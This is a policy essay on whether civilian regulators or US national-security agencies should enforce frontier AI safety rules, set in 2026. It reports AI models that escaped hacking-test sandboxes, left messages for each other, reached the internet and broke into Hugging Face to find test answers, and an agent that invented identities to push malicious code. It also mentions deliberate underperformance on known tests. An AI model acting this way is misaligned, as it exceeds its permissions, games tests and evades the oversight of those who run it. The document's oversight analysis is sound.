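# Civilian regulators and national-security agencies as enforcers of AI safety rules

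## What enforcing an AI safety rule involves, and which bodies could do it

AI safety rules aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. As with aircraft or medicines, some public body has to make sure companies follow the rules. In 2026, the United States had not settled which body would do this. Congress had passed no general AI law, and Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* described a turf war over AI oversight inside the executive branch.

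A civilian regulator or a national-security agency could enforce AI safety rules. A civilian regulator is a public body that applies published rules to companies and whose orders courts can ordinarily review. An American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A national-security agency is an intelligence, defence or state-security body whose main work is countering threats, and much of that work is classified. The one most involved with AI is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-making agency.

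### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the isolation, left messages for one another in a shared piece of company software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how far it went. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

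Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked real organisations. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), an outside contractor had mistakenly given the sandboxes internet access, and in one case a model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, reported on 4 August. During the institute's own testing, an Anthropic model that testers had deliberately connected to the internet took a series of unauthorised actions online.

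### Six powers

Enforcement is really several jobs, and a body can hold the power to do one without the others.

Before a safety rule can be enforced, somebody has to write it. A rule for cases like these might require that a model undergoing hacking tests has no route to the internet, or that a person watches the test as it runs. Gold points out that laboratories handling viruses or radioactive material work under established laws and protocols, and that AI testing has no equivalent. So it is not obvious which rule OpenAI broke, and anyone who wants to penalise the company has to use a more general law.

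An enforcer also needs the power to demand information. OpenAI voluntarily published a long account, but a company can choose what to include in such an account. Around the start of October, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026). Later that month, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

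To test or inspect, an enforcer has to look for itself. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), examines models under agreements with their developers, before and after release and often with the safeguards turned down. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). But testing a model can miss problems that an inspection of the company would find. In July, OpenAI's test environment and its supervision failed, and an evaluator who received only the model might well have missed both failures.

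The last three powers are deciding that a company broke a rule, ordering a remedy, and punishing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, shows how they differ. The attorney general alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a court will decide. He seeks an order to install monitoring and secure test environments as the remedy, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation as the punishment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents he cites as one violation, the penalty would total $200,000, so for a company of OpenAI's size the remedy probably matters far more than the fine. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over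 Hugging Face hack*.

### Who holds which power in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks. CISA is a civilian agency with a security mission, so it fits neither definition neatly. CAISI is also civilian, but it is not a regulator in the full sense because it has no binding rules to apply.

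The table shows the position in early December 2026. "By agreement" means that the developer can refuse.

| Body | Write the standard | Demand information | Test or inspect | Decide on a breach | Order a remedy | Punish | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary guidance | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No | No |
| NSA | Classified threshold for a voluntary programme | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No | No |
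| CISA | Guidance; its binding directives cover federal agencies | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No | Not on model safety |
| BIS | Yes, for exports | Yes, for exports | Exports, not model safety | Yes, for exports | Yes, by requiring a licence | Yes, for export violations | Yes, under export law |
| FTC | General rules on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | Through documents and testimony | Yes, with court review | Yes, with court review | Mainly for breaking earlier orders or rules | Yes, under consumer law |
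| State attorneys general | Mostly no; legislatures do this | Yes | Through documents and testimony | No, a court decides | Through a court | Through a court | Yes, under state law |

None of these bodies both examines models and has the power to compel anyone. BIS, the FTC and the attorneys general also have to work mostly with laws written for other purposes, although a few states now have AI laws. The FTC probably comes closest to having a full set of powers, but it focuses on harm to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

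Congress could fill some of the gaps. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would also require developers to report certain serious events, but only those that occur outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during a structured test.

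### Asking and compelling

The "No" in the NSA's row refers to the law. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director determine which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. It also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to outside partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), inferred that coverage will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

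Oversight may be firmer in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not identify the models or his sources, and he attributed the rejections to the administration rather than to the NSA, so it is unclear from his report who made the decisions or on what authority. Companies still plausibly treat a request as close to an order, since the government had already forced one developer to withdraw models in June.

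Official language has blurred the line further. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He said in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force also called incident reporting a national-security duty and not a voluntary step, but UA.News, in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, could find no stated means of monitoring and no sanction. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nothing the administration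 had released when it formed the task force gave that group a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista pointed out in *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

### The body and the legal power are separate

Civilian departments can act under security law, meaning legal powers justified by national security, as well as under ordinary public law. The Commerce Department, for example, is a civilian department that houses CAISI, which can only make requests. But in June, Commerce made Anthropic pull two models through an export-control order. Export controls are a form of security law that both civilian departments and security agencies can use.

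Civilian and security roles also mix in the other direction. Clayton, whose office oversees the intelligence agencies, leads a task force that includes the FTC's chairman, according to the Associated Press' *Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026). In principle, Congress could also give a security agency published rules to apply, with appeals to the courts. Anyone who proposes an enforcer therefore has to defend both the choice of agency and the choice of law it would act under.

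### Administrative law and classification

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the default law for most federal agencies. To make a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and explain the final version, including how it addresses the serious objections. A company harmed by the rule can sue, and the court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, which usually means that its reasons do not fit the evidence it had. Courts can use the same grounds to review many of the orders that agencies issue against individual companies.

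Several gaps in the Act matter for AI. The duty to consult does not cover military and foreign-affairs functions or non-binding guidance. Courts generally review only final decisions, so a company may have nothing to challenge if an official phones and asks it to wait. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Act, so a civilian office such as BIS can act without the procedure that people associate with civilian regulators.

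An authorised official can classify a document if its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then read it, unauthorised disclosure can be a crime, and the government can refuse freedom-of-information requests for it. Under the June order, the process for testing models' hacking ability is classified, although agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold was. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order requires no public criteria, no unclassified summary of results and no way to contest a designation. The article accepts that secrecy may be justified for some details. A published test of hacking ability could guide attackers.

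Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. CAISI, a civilian body, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

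### Why both kinds of body claim the task

Some AI risks concern both civilian and national-security agencies. Hacking is part of the NSA's work, so a model that finds software flaws interests the agency as both a threat and a tool. Biological weapons are also a security matter, but CAISI works on them too. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists among CAISI's subjects whether hostile actors could use AI models to help develop chemical or biological weapons. Some of that work requires secret knowledge, and Edwards reports that CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government.

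Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot readily stop it, is harder to assign to either civilian regulators or security agencies. The Hugging Face case involved no foreign enemy. It looks like an industrial accident in which warning signs did not reach the right people, and civilian safety regulators usually handle industrial accidents. But it was also a serious computer intrusion that used previously unknown software flaws, which security agencies usually handle. The June order fits the case badly because its 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI had no plan to release the model that did most of the damage.

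The candidates can be compared on performance, legitimacy, and accountability to courts and the public. A body performs well if it finds dangerous conduct in time and gets the company to correct it, which depends heavily on expertise and speed. No American body performed well in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI detected the intrusion themselves. A body is legitimate if it has lawful authority for what it does, uses that authority for safety rather than for another mission or political ends, and is accepted by the people it affects. It is accountable if a judge can overturn its decisions and outsiders can find out what it decided and why. A body can do well on one measure and badly on another. If VandeHei's account is right, the NSA may be catching dangerous models before release, but hardly anyone outside the government and the companies can check.

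## The case for national-security agencies

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Security officials in the Trump administration argued that intelligence agencies rather than a civilian standards body had to evaluate models like this before release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Commerce Department already ran such a body, CAISI, and did not want to lose the work.

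On 11 May, the Washington Post reported the dispute, which one source called a "knife fight", in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a model-evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that on 12 May Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a Politico conference that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, and that Commerce should also have a role.

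Himes wanted both kinds of agency to have access. Cairncross's proposal went further, since it would have put an evaluation centre under the intelligence agencies' overseer. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, sided with Himes, arguing that the intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models but should not be in charge of it. Even running the evaluations is a smaller job than enforcement. Administration officials have mostly defended early access and voluntary cooperation in public, so anyone who wants a security agency to compel companies has to extend their arguments.

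### Knowledge of threats

A civilian evaluator without access to classified information could measure an AI model's abilities accurately and still misjudge the danger. If a test shows that a model can find forty undisclosed flaws in a widely used program, for example, whether this is an emergency depends on who already knows about the flaws, what hostile governments could do with them, and which networks run the program. Much of that information is classified, and the NSA has some of it only because it breaks into foreign networks.

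The agencies may also have become better at testing AI models. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said intelligence agencies used to depend on "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, which told them what a model would probably do. The official said the government now felt ready to test models without that help. This is one anonymous person's account, and outsiders have little to check it against.

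The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean several things, from using a model through the company's own service to testing it for security. Kosiba was speaking at least partly about tools for the agency's own work. His remark is good evidence that the NSA wants access to the models, but it does not show that the agency wants to police the companies that make them.

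The NSA could brief cleared staff at a civilian regulator. Supporters of the agencies could answer that intelligence services are reluctant to share what they know, because a detailed warning can expose its source, and that the people who collected the information understand it best. I think this argument is serious for hacking but much weaker for risks on which the NSA has no special information.

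### Secure sites and secret tests

To find out whether a model could break into a hospital's network, testers reduce its safeguards, give it hacking tools and point it at realistic targets. Such tests went wrong repeatedly in 2026. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, a Meta model broke into another company's systems after a contractor misconfigured the test environment, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

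Security agencies already have isolated networks, guarded buildings and staff with clearances, and the government plans to add to them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, calls for an AI test range for national-security uses. The need for secure sites favours the NSA mainly because it has them now. A civilian laboratory with enough money could isolate a test just as well, and CAISI's agreements already allow for testing in classified settings.

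A separate argument is that the tests themselves should be secret. If the government published its benchmark, attackers could learn which abilities it considers most dangerous and which models have them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the known questions. A column in Semafor's *View* argued that the government gains a head start on offensive and defensive hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the order to CAISI to stop publishing its reviews to similar fears about misuse.

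De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but doubted that everything about the review has to be secret. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggested a public threshold for AI reviews as well, based on computing power or capability. Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number than key length, and a detailed public threshold could reveal part of the test. But a computing threshold would reveal almost nothing, and developers would at least know when to expect a review.

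### Speed

At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 4 August, Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the necessary process. According to Nextgov/FCW, he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

Cairncross's argument has some merit. A binding federal rule often takes more than a year, whereas officials finished the voluntary framework under the June order in about two months. But they were quick because they wrote a voluntary document without public consultation, which a civilian agency can also do. CAISI, for example, signed its testing agreements without making any rule. The argument therefore counts against detailed regulation by any agency and only weakly favours the NSA. It also assumes that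 companies will cooperate when an official phones them.

His remarks at the Billington cybersecurity summit in September fit the security case better. He said the United States and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. The aim is for defenders to use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic had already tried this on its own by giving Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. Under the June order, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, sets up a clearinghouse with advice from the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

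Bessent defended the order in the Senate on 3 June, saying it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told him a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. Warner's objection is awkward for the administration because he shares its premise that the threat is urgent. If officials are right about that, it is hard to see why a company should be free to ignore the threat.

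### Theft by foreign states

A trained model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision and usually remove its safeguards. A rival can also use distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of trying to distil American frontier models illegally, CyberScoop reported.

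During the Cold War, much of the most sensitive American technology was in government laboratories and classified programmes. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, argued that much of it is now in private companies, that Chinese intelligence has every reason to follow it there, and that American security institutions must do the same. NSPM-11 gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The help offered includes threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly hackers attack a company's systems, staff vetting, and better physical and computer security at data centres.

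The case for the security agencies is strongest on theft. A civilian safety regulator would be unlikely to discover that a foreign service had recruited an engineer at an AI company, and it would not know what to do next. But an agency that is good at protecting developers from spies will not necessarily be good at investigating those developers. A developer wants help when its model is stolen, but when a model escapes from a badly supervised test, the developer may be at fault and may want to keep the details to itself.

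Most of NSPM-11 concerns the government's own use of AI, which it aims to speed up. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that had made CAISI's predecessor the main government contact for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 does not give the NSA power over a developer's safety practices, but it gives agencies commercial leverage by directing them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies also had 120 days to submit standard methods, which they may classify, for testing AI in national-security settings.

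### From the draft to the signed order

In mid-May the White House seemed to want the intelligence agencies to lead on testing, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported. CyberScoop's sources said the draft order would let the government study a model for 90 days before public release, with the NSA carrying out classified evaluations. This arrangement was also voluntary. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before it was due, saying he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

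Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a review period of up to 30 days, a third as long as in the draft. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Bessent told senators the next day that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, but Sacks's description contradicts that. The cut also weakens the argument about gaining time, since the government has less time to examine a model.

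Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process. They had to consult Commerce, through the institute that houses CAISI, but Commerce does not lead any part of it.

1. **The benchmark.** The officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model.
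2. **The determination.** The NSA's director makes it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the text has the director set the threshold. Defense One and others take it that the director also decides which models pass it.
3. **Government access.** A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch.
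4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose together which outsiders get the model early. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
5. **No licensing.** Because the section rules out mandatory licensing, testers who found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day would get no power from it to stop the release.

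### An imaginary model

Suppose a company called Larkspur has built a closed model, meaning one it keeps on its own computers. It plans to make the model available to trusted partners on 31 March 2027 and to the public on 20 April.

| Date | What happens | Can Larkspur refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Larkspur asks officials whether the model is likely to be covered | Yes, it does not have to ask |
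| February | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | No, and the order offers no appeal |
| 1 March | Larkspur gives the government access for 30 days | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| March | Officials test how well the model can hack | Yes, because access depends on agreement |
| Late March | Larkspur and officials choose the trusted partners | Yes |
| 31 March and 20 April | Larkspur releases the model to partners, then to everyone | It needs no permission |

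Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to what happens in February. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. Koopman is right about the text, but the label alone doesn't require Larkspur to do anything. If Larkspur never hands the model over, the NSA may be unable to test it until the public launch, which is too late for a pre-release review.

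The label could still hurt the company, because customers might read it as a warning and officials might cite it when they use some other power against the company. Refusing to cooperate carries a similar risk. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed to the Defense Department's decision in February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute wasn't about safety testing, but Larkspur's lawyers would bring it up before advising the company to refuse in March.

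At least one company, OpenAI, has agreed to have a model reviewed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The order does not classify the framework, but an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so some of those who have to follow it are working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

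Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings, chiefly through an earlier report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. According to these people, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national-security risk", but defines neither term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part, so the NSA's director may decide on the label without controlling the review. Officials also asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

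The framework limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would matter a great deal, because companies often use their best models internally for some time before anyone outside sees them. But the limit would last only up to 30 days and apply to a model close to launch, so it would not affect most of that internal use.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. Nolan noted that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American programme could hardly have reached those companies anyway. The exclusion makes more difference to American developers, and it is hard to defend on security grounds. Checks before release matter more for open models, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model but nobody can recall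 weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reasons for the exclusion are probably commercial and diplomatic. On the day of the White House meeting, Cairncross said in Las Vegas that the administration wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI. Some makers of open models also object to the exclusion, because they fear that customers will choose closed models that look government-approved.

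By mid-October the White House had still not released the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models the framework covers among the points still unclear.

### Dangers other than hacking

The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. Uren made this objection before the order existed, arguing that chemical and biological weapons are serious concerns but outside the NSA's expertise, and that no single agency has all the necessary expertise. The framework's reference to national-security risks might be broader than the order's test, but nobody has defined the phrase, so companies cannot rely on it.

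Supporters can reply that hacking was the most urgent danger in 2026 and that it made sense to begin where the NSA is strong. The agency's work has since extended beyond hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that the NSA, CISA and CAISI's parent institute published on 16 October for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices deal with control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Some of the examples, such as moving physical machinery or making payments without authorisation, do not involve hacking. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and to build ways to stop the agents quickly.

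This advice is sensible and bears directly on what happened at OpenAI. It is also voluntary, and CAISI helped write it, so it is a stronger argument for cooperation between civilian and national-security bodies than for leadership by the NSA.

The order also does little about models with no planned release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Bessent in August about "undisclosed models", which companies have trained but not shown to anyone outside. He asked how developers will contain these models and how hard it would be for China to steal them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The NSA is well placed to help prevent theft. But an inspector checking containment would have to enter a company months before any launch, possibly against its wishes, and the June order gives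 the NSA no authority to do that.

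## The case for a civilian regulator

Under the June order a developer can refuse a review, and almost nobody outside the government can read the test. A digital-rights group, a conservative essayist and people who work on national security objected to this arrangement. Several of them want a civilian body to run the reviews instead, under a law passed by Congress.

### Rules that a company can read

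Merve Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) argues against the NSA's role by comparing the June order with how the government approves drugs, oversees vehicle safety and grants environmental permits. In those fields, agencies publish their criteria, take public comment and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, found little of this in the order, which also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

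A company can use a published rule both to plan its work and to challenge a regulator's decision. Suppose a rule said that a model undergoing hacking tests must have no route to the internet. A developer could check its sandboxes before starting, and if the regulator fined it anyway, it could show a judge its network settings to argue that it had complied. A developer whose model the NSA labels "covered" may never have seen the criteria for that label, which would leave it unable to argue this way.

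Stephen Pimentel made a conservative version of the case in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI to the deep-state bureaucracy?* (2026). He accepted that the security agencies are capable and that the hacking threat is real, but objected that the order moves technical judgement away from the open, collaborative culture of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. He added that the rural hospitals and community banks the order is supposed to protect have no cleared staff, so they have to wait for whatever the government decides to pass on.

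### Dangers beyond hacking

Hickok objected that the order's focus on hacking leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. Congress can make a civilian regulator's remit as wide as it wants. The leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models that help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It also covers models that evade their developer's control, or that carry out a cyberattack or something like theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight. It would let officials act on a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the bill could apply to a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

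The bill is still much narrower than Hickok would like. It does not cover privacy and applies only to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Congress could also widen the NSA's task by statute, but then a signals-intelligence agency would be judging biological hazards and badly supervised experiments, which are far from its main work.

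### Findings that outsiders can check

If a regulator publishes its tests and results, other researchers can look for mistakes, and a hospital or a foreign ministry can use the results when choosing a model. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. She also expects foreign businesses to avoid depending on models that the US government can switch off overnight. That second worry applies to civilian agencies too, since the Commerce Department, which is civilian, made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

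Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, thinks a court-reviewable American process could win allies back. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed that allied governments accept one another's security evaluations, so that companies would not have to repeat tests in each country. His precedent is FedRAMP, which gives cloud services a security authorisation that federal agencies can reuse. FedRAMP helped American agencies buy cloud services, but those agencies are part of the same government. Foreign buyers might be harder to persuade, and the European Union already has its own AI Office.

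A civilian agency will not necessarily publish its reports. Hickok calls the halt to CAISI's public reports censorship, and the halt shows how little protection a civilian office has if no statute requires it to publish.

### The call for Congress to act

The June export-control order made the argument more urgent. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thought the order had a plausible legal basis. But he was troubled that a letter with no stated standard, based on disputed technical facts, could shut down a company's best models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he concluded that if Washington is going to treat frontier models as assets it can switch on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

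Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar a few days before the letter arrived. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The proposal would have bound his own company, which makes it more credible. But a large developer can afford a licensing process that a small one can't, so his support doesn't show that the process would be fair.

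The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration had created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. If so, the country already has a licensing system, and the remaining question is whether a statute governs it.

Rasser notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. But Blaze Media reports that Google and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported the June order, which gave the main role to the NSA. The companies' cooperation with CAISI is good evidence that they find it useful, but only weak evidence that they want it to have power over them, since they can withdraw from both arrangements.

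### Three state laws

Some states already have AI safety laws for civilian authorities to enforce. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state is therefore mostly enforcing promises that the company wrote itself, and a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent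 danger of death or serious injury.

New York requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the companies, and the state has already opened registration. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws have no such requirement.

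Nobody could have broken the New York or Illinois law yet. California's law, SB 53, could have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, but the attorney general sued OpenAI under more general laws instead. This may be partly because SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require anyone to report the break-in, even though it is the best-known case of a model escaping its developer's control.

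The federal government has also tried to weaken state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge these laws. In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law.

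### Proposals for a new agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would examine each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer was running its own safety tests, and issue written findings. If someone reported a serious and immediate threat, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours. It could then order a temporary remedy, and it would have to give the company a full written decision within 30 days.

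The remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) might require only a repair and some monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to criminals could stay available, but to fewer customers and with closer logging. To keep any restriction in place, officials would need independent confirmation of the problem, and the restriction would lapse if they missed a deadline. In June, by contrast, the government's order took two models offline worldwide, and the public waited 18 days to get one of them back.

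CAISI is far from ready for this. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, which Rasser compares to the price of one fighter jet. That is a small sum for the government, but CAISI would also have to recruit people whom AI companies pay extremely well.

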